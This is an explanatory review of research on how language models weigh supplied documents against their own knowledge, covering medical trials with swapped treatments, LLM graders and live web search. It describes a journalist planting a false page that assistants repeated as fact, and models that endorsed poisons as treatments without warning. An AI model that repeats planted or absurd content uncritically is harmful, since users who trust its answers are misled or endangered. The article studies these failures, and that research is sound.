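- **Plausibly contradicting.** A real passage that supports the other answer.
- **Implausibly contradicting.** A version of the agreeing passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to conflict with common knowledge or logic. The example it had to imitate has the United States Navy adopting a torpedo in 1752, before the country existed.

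The researchers used these passages in five tasks. The model had to copy the sentence that answers the question, answer only from the passage, answer only from its own knowledge, combine the two, or read two opposing passages and report both answers. All but the first task used multiple-choice questions with four options.

When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it was told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. The table gives the scores of the five open models.

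| Model | Passage only: agreeing | Passage only: plausible | Passage only: implausible | Own knowledge: agreeing | Own knowledge: plausible | Own knowledge: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
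| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |

When told to answer from their own knowledge, all the models did worst with the plausible contradiction. The pattern varied more when they were told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, OLMo2-13B scored about as well as guessing even when the passage agreed with what it knew, so its other passage-only scores are hard to interpret.

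The losses don't come from trouble reading the contradicting passages. In the copying task, contradictions made little difference, and some models did slightly better with implausible passages. The models could find the relevant sentence but often did not answer from it.

Firmer wording did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues tested three wordings on two models: "try to answer", a neutral version, and "you MUST strictly and exclusively use". Across all tasks, Mistral's average rose from 45.7% with the weakest wording to 49.5% with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%. In the own-knowledge task, Mistral's scores with agreeing and plausible passages differed by about 30 points under every wording.

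The own-knowledge scores measure whether a model followed the instruction, not whether its answer was true. The plausible passages are real, and the datasets accept both answers, so a model that switched to the passage's answer was not necessarily wrong. Some pairs also barely conflict. For a question about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, one source describes the many residents who fish and another says that many work in fields such as IT and medicine, and both can be true. A model told to answer from its "own belief" might also count what it has just read as part of that belief. These problems may help explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse with plausible passages than the newer commercial models did with false sentences, although the models also differed.

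### Why both kinds of leak matter

Suppose a contract has an unusual notice period of 45 days, and a tenant asks a language model what the contract requires. If the model answers from memory, it may give the more usual 30 days, and the tenant will believe the figure comes from the contract.

The model may also use the document when told not to, which can make an error look confirmed. An editor might paste in an article and ask the model to check a claim from its own knowledge. If the model takes its answer from the article, the editor will mistake one source for two that agree.

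Text in the prompt can affect a model's answer even when the text gives no reason to change that answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a false statement in the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, when the statement was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier response.

### Adding reasons or repeating the passage

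Sun and colleagues also tested two ways of making the passage more influential. They had GPT-4o add an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, or they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation.

Explanations generally helped when the model had to use the passage and hurt when it had to use its own knowledge. When the contradiction was plausible, adding an explanation raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 70.2% to 85.5% but lowered its score on the own-knowledge task from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repetition helped at least as much on the passage-only task and hurt less on the own-knowledge task.

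Repetition had a drawback when the model had to report both sides. In 23.1% of their errors on the task with two opposing passages, the models gave only the answer that contradicted their belief. When the researchers repeated the passage supporting that answer, the share rose to 48.1%. A developer who repeats a document to make a model read it carefully may therefore also make the model ignore other documents.

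### Models that grade answers

Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers against a reference answer. This is a passage-only task, because the grading model should compare the two answers without relying on what it learned in training. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades on 50 examples with those of two people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person.

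In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The answer under review agreed, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The objection was sensible, but the answer should have been marked correct under the rules of the test.

Fifty examples are too few to measure the problem well. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on four question sets. They changed the reference answer, for example by replacing Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper or an unrelated person. A judge should then accept answers that match the new reference and reject those that match the old one.

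With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but with plausible replacements it fell only from 99.1% to 77.1%. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own belief, so the judges could do the task and failed mainly when the reference contradicted that belief.

Instructions only partly solved the problem. Telling GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, though doing so helped with plausible replacements.

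Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of model judges, but in their tests GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, which suggests otherwise. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8.

These results also count against Sun and colleagues' suggestion that the bias may be worse in stronger models. Their evidence is the steep fall in GPT-5.2's own-knowledge score, but that fall shows that GPT-5.2 relied too much on the supplied text, whereas a biased judge relies on it too little. GPT-5.2's large loss on the passage-only task would have been better evidence.

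### Asking what the passage's author thinks

Another approach is to reword the question so that the model can't answer it from memory. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, turns the passage into a statement by someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". One altered passage named Bosco as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 gave the actual performer, Lady Gaga, when asked who performed, but answered Bosco when asked who performed in Bob's opinion.

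The table gives GPT-3.5's memorization ratio on Natural Questions passages with swapped names. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained up to 16 worked examples, with either ordinary or altered passages.

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
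| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction to read the passage | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Asking for Bob's opinion worked better than a direct instruction, but the examples made a larger difference. Ordinary examples made the model more likely to keep to its remembered answer, perhaps because it could have answered the example questions from memory. When the passages were accurate, the rewording did little harm. Without examples, 92.1% of replies to the plain question contained the right answer, compared with 90.5% for the combined prompt.

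The method avoids the conflict instead of resolving it, since the fact that Bob holds a false belief doesn't contradict the model's knowledge of the halftime show. It therefore suits people who want to know a document's claims. Zhou and colleagues assume the document is reliable and don't offer the method as a way to check.

Later researchers have kept using the opinion prompt. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) compares its own method with this prompt and others, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) still credits such prompts with making answers more faithful. Newer models may need them less, since the eight models Jeripity Venkata tested followed single false sentences almost every time after a plain instruction.

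### Telling a model to check the passage

Developers who don't want to choose a source in advance might ask the model to check the passage first. In FutureBench, Lai and Huang tested an instruction to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline. They compared this with the neutral instruction described earlier, which allowed both sources and asked for the answer the model believed.

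For events before the models' cutoffs, the instruction to verify made all five models accept more false answers. The rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

The instruction combined a check with a rule that the answer must come from the passage. To separate them, Lai and Huang told models to give the passage priority without checking it. On 902 questions about later events, all five models gave the false answer about 97% of the time. Adding the check lowered the rate in every model, by 17.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 for o4-mini. The priority rule therefore seems to have caused the harm, although the prompts also differed in other wording. A model that checks only for relevance and coherence will not detect that a well-written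 passage is false.

A different instruction warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. When told to verify, GPT-5.1 had switched from a correct answer to the false one on 552 questions. With the warning, it answered 546 of those correctly, and o4-mini answered 611 of the 707 on which it had switched. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

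That last result depends on the models' knowledge being mostly right about those events. The warning was of little use for events after o4-mini's cutoff, because the model had no knowledge of them to rely on. It gave the false answer 75.2% of the time with the warning, compared with 82.3% under the neutral instruction.

### Questions that need both sources

Some questions require a model to accept a premise that contradicts its memory while using the rest of what it knows. To answer "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", the model has to set aside the real location of Paris but remember that the tower is in Paris. An instruction to use only the premise or only memory would exclude a fact the model needs for the answer.

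Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions about causes, which a model would get right 50% of the time by guessing. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o that they fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

| Premise | Example | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
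| Agrees with memory | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve his health? | 60% to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts memory | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 | Higher than before |

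The low scores for contradicting premises may be partly due to the questions. The prompt told the model to assume the premise, but one version also invited it to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A model that answered "no" about the cacti might have been doing that, since heavy rain is bad for real cacti.

To study fine-tuning without such ambiguities, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts until the models could combine two facts to answer new questions. They then fine-tuned the models on questions with a false premise. The premise changed the first fact needed in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

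The model first learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. This gives the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question, because "Italy" is in the premise, but the model would also answer "Canada" to the same question if the premise were that New York is in Canada. It never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. Fine-tuning on a new format with no conflict worked perfectly, so the failure was not simply due to forgetting old facts during further training.

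When training included false-premise questions from the start, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. The model learned faster when a marker identified those questions. So a small network can learn when a premise should override its memory, but brief fine-tuning may teach it to copy instead.

### What an instruction can guarantee

An instruction can greatly change how often a model uses each source, but the other source can still influence the answer. Someone who needs the model's own answer can rule out the document's influence by asking the question in a new conversation without it, but no similar step removes what the model learned in training. Someone who needs the document's answer can ask the model to quote the sentence that supports it and then look for that sentence in the document, since conflict between the sources affected copying least in Sun and colleagues' tests.

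Pham Van and Tran object to any rule fixed in advance because even a model that followed such instructions perfectly would be correct only when the chosen source was correct. The developer of a search assistant, for example, has to write the instruction before knowing which pages the search will return.

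## How do models handle false documents in medicine and in live web search?

Most of the experiments described so far used trivia or exam questions, with passages the experimenters chose. Mistakes can do more harm in medicine, which is why Wu and colleagues included drug doses among their altered facts. In live web search, software picks the documents, and usually nobody checks them before the model reads them.

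### Clinical trials with the treatment replaced

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than an alternative. Each question came with reports of the clinical trials that experts had used to answer it in a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical evidence. In one trial, for example, 7% of children who took ibuprofen for an ear infection were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% of those who took a placebo.

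The researchers then had GPT-5-mini replace every mention of the treatment in both the question and the reports, and leave the rest unchanged. In one version of the ear infection trial, the children receive "hammer" instead of ibuprofen. The dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items of four kinds.

| Replacement | Examples | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | blirbex, blazik | 203 |
| Treatment for another condition | penicillin, insulin | 203 |
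| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | 203 |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas, heroin | 200 |

GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions. For substances such as cocaine, Mo and colleagues added "toxic dose" to the name to make the danger unmistakable.

They tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and several small open models. None is among the leading models of late 2026. They used four prompts: the question alone, the question with the reports, the question and reports with an instruction to be sceptical, and the question and reports with an instruction to act as an experienced clinician who writes Cochrane reviews. The models could answer that the outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or they could answer "Uncertain". In a second format, they answered freely and another model sorted the replies into the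 same four categories.

The researchers measured the share of replies that chose "Uncertain" (the *"Uncertain" rate*) and the share that matched the experts' answer for the original treatment (the *evidence adherence rate*). If experts concluded that ibuprofen gives more pain relief than a placebo, a model adheres to the evidence when it gives the same answer for a hammer.

Adherence also depends on how well a model reads the trials. A model that accepted the hammer as a treatment but misread the percentages would count as not adhering. The most informative comparison is therefore between the same model's answers for the original treatment and for its replacement.

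When the models had only the question, replacing the treatment made them choose "Uncertain" more often and match the experts less often. When they also had the reports, their answers barely changed, even if the replacement was an object or a poison. The clinician prompt made no difference. The sceptical prompt raised the "Uncertain" rate, but it did so for real treatments too. The average gap between replaced and real treatments stayed below 13 percentage points for every model. Llama 3.1 405B was about as insensitive to the replacements as the 8-billion-parameter version, and a model with extra medical training did no better.

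Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because a nonsense word looks much like the name of a new drug, and researchers do test existing drugs on new conditions. But the models treated mustard gas in nearly the same way, which is worrying.

### What the models wrote about hammers and poisons

Mo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether each model's written reasoning recognized that the replacement was implausible. Its labels matched human labels in 90% of a sample of 70. When given the reports, models almost never said outright that a treatment was implausible. For poisons, up to 80% of responses showed no sign of doubt. The researchers also searched 1,600 responses for refusals and found none.

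There were exceptions, including one response that questioned the validity of a trial report because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. More often, responses that mentioned something odd explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" and concluded that pain relief was higher than with a placebo. It had apparently inferred the original drug from the rest of the report, and its answer is correct for ibuprofen. The 2021 experiments had the same weakness, because the text around a swapped name still points to the original. Such reinterpretations may help explain why models showed the most awareness of objects in their reasoning but were less likely to answer "Uncertain" for them than for poisons. They can't explain most of the results, because they became much rarer once the reports were present.

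Removing the reports did not make the models reliably cautious either. Asked about heroin, GPT-5-mini chose "Uncertain" because it had no study data, and did not warn that heroin is dangerous. Asked in the free format whether sarin, a nerve agent, improves patients' health more than ordinary support, it made up a result in which both groups improved equally. In a question about mustard gas and HIV, it ignored the gas and discussed zidovudine, an HIV drug. So the model gave some unsafe answers even without a false document, because it tended to answer as if the question were a familiar medical one.

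### The toaster

Mo and colleagues also examined the internal numbers Qwen2.5-7B produced as it processed a trial in which the treatment was "toaster". They trained a probe to separate 50 everyday objects from 50 treatments, using the model's numbers for each term on its own. The probe was correct about 95% of the time. They then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the trial reports.

At first, the probe classified "toaster" as an object, but after about six mentions it consistently classified the word as a treatment. The shift was incomplete when the researchers inserted "toaster" into random sentences from other trial reports. Medical vocabulary alone was therefore not enough, and the text had to use the word consistently as a treatment.

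The result supports a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that the model rapidly loses its original knowledge. Reading a document does not change the model's weights, and its internal numbers for a word normally reflect how the surrounding text uses that word. A person reading a report about "toaster therapy" would also start to treat "toaster" as the name of a therapy, without forgetting what a toaster is. The test also covers only one word in one model, and Mo and colleagues did not alter the internal numbers to see whether the answer would change.

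### Does the task invite compliance?

The questions begin with words such as "Given these studies", and under the basic prompt the model must answer concisely from the article summaries. In that prompt, "Higher" means the evidence shows a higher outcome with the treatment, and "Uncertain" is for weak, imprecise or missing evidence. Replacing a drug's name doesn't make the numbers less precise, so a model that answers "Higher" for the hammer may be accurately reporting the document's contents.

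A model that adheres to the evidence would not always endorse the poison. For 46.3% of the original questions, the experts found no difference between the treatments, so the expected answer is that the poison did not improve the outcome.

The sceptical prompt is a fairer test of whether models will reject absurd evidence. It instructs them to question whether claims are plausible and to lean towards "Uncertain" if they are not, so an increase of less than 13 points is hard to excuse. The models also wrote a rationale before choosing an option, but they rarely used it to warn that nobody should treat a child with a hammer, which they could have done while still reporting the trial's result.

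The results are therefore better evidence that these models fail to warn about absurd documents than that they believe poisons are effective treatments. Mo and colleagues say that it is usually desirable for a model to follow its context and that they don't know where the boundary between faithfulness and safety should be, but they object that the models seem to have no boundary at all. They also tried two remedies on two small models. One had Gemini flag suspicious claims in the reports, and the other showed the model its own earlier answer alongside the reports. Both made the models slightly more doubtful but did not solve the problem, so the researchers expect a solution to require changes to training.

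### Discharge notes and Reddit posts

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked models to look for mistakes, a task that does not invite compliance. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes three kinds of test material in its press release *Can Medical AI Lie?*: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

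Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the researchers put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models, but the press release gives nine models and over a million prompts. With a neutral prompt, the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 32% across all the material.

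Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in the press release that for these models a claim's correctness matters less than "how it is written". The comparison between genres doesn't establish this, because both the claims and the style differed. Doctors invented the recommendations for the discharge notes, whereas the Reddit claims were myths already in circulation. A model's training data probably includes many corrections of a popular myth but none of a newly invented recommendation. Advice to drink cold milk also sounds less dangerous than many health myths, so the models might have accepted it on Reddit too. Acceptance was also low for the physicians' scenarios, which further suggests that clinical writing alone isn't enough to make a false claim convincing. A direct test would put the same false recommendation in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

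The researchers varied the wording of the prompt while keeping the claim the same. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when they added that a senior clinician endorsed the recommendation, and to 34% when they added a warning of serious consequences from ignoring it. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. The effect of the clinician was far smaller than that of the "subject expert" in Ravikiran and Vohra's exam questions. Perhaps an endorsement has less influence when the model's task is to judge the endorsed claim.

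Acceptance of false claims varied far more between models than between prompts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of them, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, accepted over 60%. Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused nearly every query. The acceptance rates cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim, true or false, would also score well. The models also had to either accept or reject each claim and could not express partial doubt.

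### An invented page that assistants repeated

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested commercial products by publishing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

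According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, both repeated the claim almost word for word. Claude did not repeat it. It may have judged the page unreliable, or its search may not have found the page.

Germain also made up a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject, Google's summary named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

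These cases are not really context-memory conflicts, because a model has no stored answer about which journalist eats the most hot dogs for the page to contradict. The nearest experiment is FutureBench's set of questions about events after a model's cutoff, where GPT-5.1 accepted most of the false passages. A more cautious assistant could still have told users that the only source was the winner's own website.

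Germain also found serious examples. An AI product had falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", and answers to questions about hair transplant clinics and gold investments came from companies' own promotional material.

The answers about hot dogs changed after news outlets reported the hoax. When Gizmodo asked the same question later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive eating. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of well-known journalists. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's claim, dismissed it as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to reports about the experiment.

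Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that named her as the champion, but an assistant still named Germain. He suspects this was because several other pages had repeated his claim by then, including the BBC article that called it false. If he is right, even a page that debunks a claim can make an assistant more likely to repeat it, but this is a guess about one case.

### False stories that fact-checkers had covered

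Chatbots did much better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which NPR published in August 2026, describes 30 questions about 15 false stories spread since December 2025 by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. Each story had one neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

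The researchers put these questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. A response succeeded if it corrected the false story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question about the monastery.

NPR counted responses that failed only in part as failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph.

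The summaries shown above search results did worse. Google's corrected most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few cases.

NPR also compared these products with ordinary search results, this time counting only complete failures. A chatbot or summary failed if it did not challenge the story in any way, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Search engines failed more often than chatbots but less often than AI summaries. The comparison favors search engines, because a page of links passes if it contains one accurate article, even if nobody clicks on it.

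Google objected that such questions are rare in ordinary use and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair, since a test of 15 false stories can't show how often users receive false answers. The test also can't show whether the chatbots would accept true stories that sound like propaganda, because every story was false.

### Why the results differ

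The results most likely differed because a search could find other sources on the stories in NPR's test, while the false page was the only one about the hot dog contest. News organizations had reported the events behind NPR's stories, and NewsGuard had fact-checked each story. An assistant that searched for the monastery could find accounts of the Russian attack, so it had to choose between conflicting sources instead of relying on a single page.

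A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, supports this explanation. He found that AI tools give false information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources also appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successes. Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better on such questions if their training data includes fact-checking articles. Accurate sources can therefore help both when a search finds them and when the model has already learned from them.

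The change in the hot dog answers also fits, because the question stayed the same while reports of the hoax appeared. But the companies knew about the hoax and may have corrected those answers directly. Companies do sometimes act on individual questions. For example, after NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

The two tests differ in other ways too. NPR collected its answers five months after Germain's experiment, so the products may have improved. Companies may also train their models to recognize state propaganda, but few would prepare for false claims about hot dogs. Bing's summaries mostly failed on stories that the chatbots usually corrected, so access to an accurate record does not guarantee a good answer.

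NPR's success rate therefore applies to false stories that someone has already investigated. A newly invented claim about a small company or a little-known person is more like the hot dog contest, because an assistant may find only the page that makes the claim.

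## Should an assistant be faithful to the document or correct about the world?

NPR and NewsGuard scored chatbots on factual correctness, whereas Longpre and colleagues had scored models on faithfulness to the passage. Researchers building automatic summarizers were arguing about these two standards before most people had used a chat assistant.

### True additions to a summary

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from computer systems and one from a journalist. They called a summary *hallucinated* if any part of it lacked support in the article. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents something in the article, while an *extrinsic* one adds something the article doesn't contain. For an article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate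 for mayor of London, one system produced an intrinsic hallucination by describing his rival Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". Another produced an extrinsic one by adding that the election was in 2016, which was true.

More than 70% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, but so did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which often give background that the rest of the article leaves out. A strict faithfulness rule would therefore reject most of them. Maynez and colleagues argued for allowing true additions, though they reported that researchers had reached no consensus on the question. Even for the best system, however, over 90% of hallucinations were wrong.

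Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found a larger share of true additions. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that BART, a newer system, wrote of BBC articles. The article supported 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were true additions, and 14.8% were additions that were false or that the annotators could not confirm. In one summary, "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps readers who don't know who he is. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries and counted a summary as false if it had one false detail.

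Correcting an article's mistake contradicts the article, unlike adding a detail such as Juncker's title. In the 2020 study, Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to mark a summary as false if it contradicted the article, so a justified correction would have counted as an error. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over documents, still defines faithfulness strictly, counting a step as faithful only if every claim in it comes from the supplied text or follows logically from it.

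### One faulty leaflet and five requests

The right standard depends partly on what the user wants. Suppose a clinic's leaflet lists the maximum adult dose of paracetamol as 8 grams a day, when the usual maximum is 4. Five people give the leaflet to an assistant.

| Request | Main response | Where the correction belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize this leaflet | The leaflet gives a maximum of 8 grams | In a note beside the figure |
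| Translate it into Spanish | 8 grams, as in the original | In a note outside the translation |
| Put the doses in a spreadsheet | 8 grams | In a separate column |
| What is the maximum daily dose? | 4 grams | In the answer, which mentions that the leaflet differs |
| I've had 4 grams today. Can I take more? | No | At the start, as a warning about the leaflet |

The person who wants a translation may be checking the clinic's leaflets for mistakes, and an assistant that silently changed 8 to 4 would hide one. A spreadsheet often goes to another program, which may ignore a note or fail because of it, so the correction should be kept separate from the data. The fourth person has not asked about the leaflet. If they had added "according to this leaflet", the answer would be 8 grams, with a warning. For the fifth person, the leaflet is only one piece of evidence about what is safe, and its figure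 is wrong.

Sun and colleagues also varied what the model had to do with a passage, but they gave an explicit instruction for each task. Real requests are often vaguer. Someone who pastes in the leaflet and writes "Tell me about the dose" could mean either the leaflet's figure or the safe one, so the assistant needs a default.

### The case for following the document

Many documents contain facts that no model could have learned, such as a company's new prices, a patient's test results or yesterday's court ruling. A model's memory of the usual price is a poor reason to doubt the price on this year's list. An assistant that "corrects" unusual figures would get wrong the details the user supplied the document to provide.

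People also have good reasons to work with text they know is false. A historian may want a summary of a medieval medical treatise, and a debater may want the strongest points from an opponent's speech. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that models should be able to answer in line with a given text even when the answer is inaccurate. It describes this as hard for current models because developers have prioritized accuracy about the world.

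The third reason is that a reader can check a faithful answer against the document, but an answer from memory gives the reader no source to check. This supports a stricter rule. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to decline when the document lacks the necessary information, and treats a correct answer in that situation as a possible sign that the model used its memory. A lawyer who asks what a case file contains needs to know that information is missing, even if the model could have answered correctly without it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, gives a similar reason for testing whether the model will answer "unknown" when case materials are incomplete.

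### The case for being correct

The most serious objection to faithfulness is that a faithful answer can hurt someone, as the leaflet shows. Mo and colleagues, whose models accepted trial reports about mustard gas, suggest that a model should question improbable evidence as a healthcare provider would.

Faithful answers can also spread errors. A reader of the original leaflet might notice its odd layout or its age, but a clean summary removes those clues. If someone then publishes the summary, a search tool may later retrieve it as another source for the same error.

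Finally, most people who ask about a dose want the correct one. They supply the leaflet because they assume it's right, and they wouldn't want its answer if they knew it was wrong. On this view, an assistant that repeats the leaflet's answer serves the user badly by taking the request too literally.

All these arguments assume that the assistant is right and the document is wrong. If the assistant's knowledge is out of date, its correction could be the harmful error that spreads. The case for following the document also holds only if the user knows that the assistant took the answer from the document without checking it.

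Developers may not be able to improve both faithfulness to the document and correctness about the world at once. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context.

### Trust that varies by case

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should decide each time. They call this *situated faithfulness*: the model uses its own knowledge when that is more reliable, and the document when the document is. They measure it as the average of two accuracies:

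SF = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) / 2

At best, a model is always right when given a true document. When given a false one, its accuracy can't exceed its closed-book accuracy, because a false document doesn't help it answer questions it couldn't already answer. If half the documents are false, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly without a document can therefore score at most (100 + 80) / 2, or 90%.

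One of their datasets uses Reddit posts in which people made real factual mistakes. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of the questions correctly without a supplied text. With an ordinary prompt, it was right 96.0% of the time when the supplied text was true and 12.5% when it was false, an average of 54.3%. The researchers also tried warning the model that the text might be wrong, telling it to use its own judgement, and putting the question before the text. With these changes, accuracy fell to 91.5% with true texts but rose to 79.0% with false ones, an average of 85.3%.

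Despite its name, situated faithfulness is a standard of correctness. It suits the last two requests about the leaflet, but it would count an accurate translation of "8 grams" as a mistake. The score also gives true and false documents equal weight, although in many collections nearly all the documents are true. The warning lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 4.5 points on true texts and raised it by 66.5 points on false ones. Based on those figures, the warning improves overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of the texts are false.

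A simple calculation shows how a model's trust should vary. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Let m be the probability that the model's memory is right and d the probability that the document is right. Assume that their errors are independent, and ignore cases in which both are wrong. When the two disagree:

Probability that memory is right = m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + d(1 − m)]

If the model's memory is right on 90% of questions and the document on 80%, memory is right and the document wrong on 18% of questions (0.9 × 0.2). The document is right and memory wrong on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). Memory is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The table shows two other cases.

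| Situation | Memory right | Document right | Memory right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact, ordinary document | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Familiar fact, carefully edited document | 90% | 99% | 8% |
| Fact that has probably changed | 5% | 80% | 1% |

Under these assumptions, trusting memory is the better choice only when it is more reliable than the document for that kind of question. In the third case, the document is no more reliable than in the first, but correcting it would almost always be a mistake.

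The assumptions matter. In the third case, both sources are wrong on 19% of all questions, so the document is much less safe than one would think from the 1% figure. Errors are also often correlated. If the model and the leaflet's author learned a mistake from the same website, they will agree, and no one will see a conflict.

What the assistant should do also depends on the consequences of a mistake, as well as the probability of one. Even an 8% chance that the leaflet is wrong would justify a warning about the dose, because without it someone could suffer liver failure, while a needless warning would only lead to a call to a pharmacist.

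### Reporting the document and flagging the error

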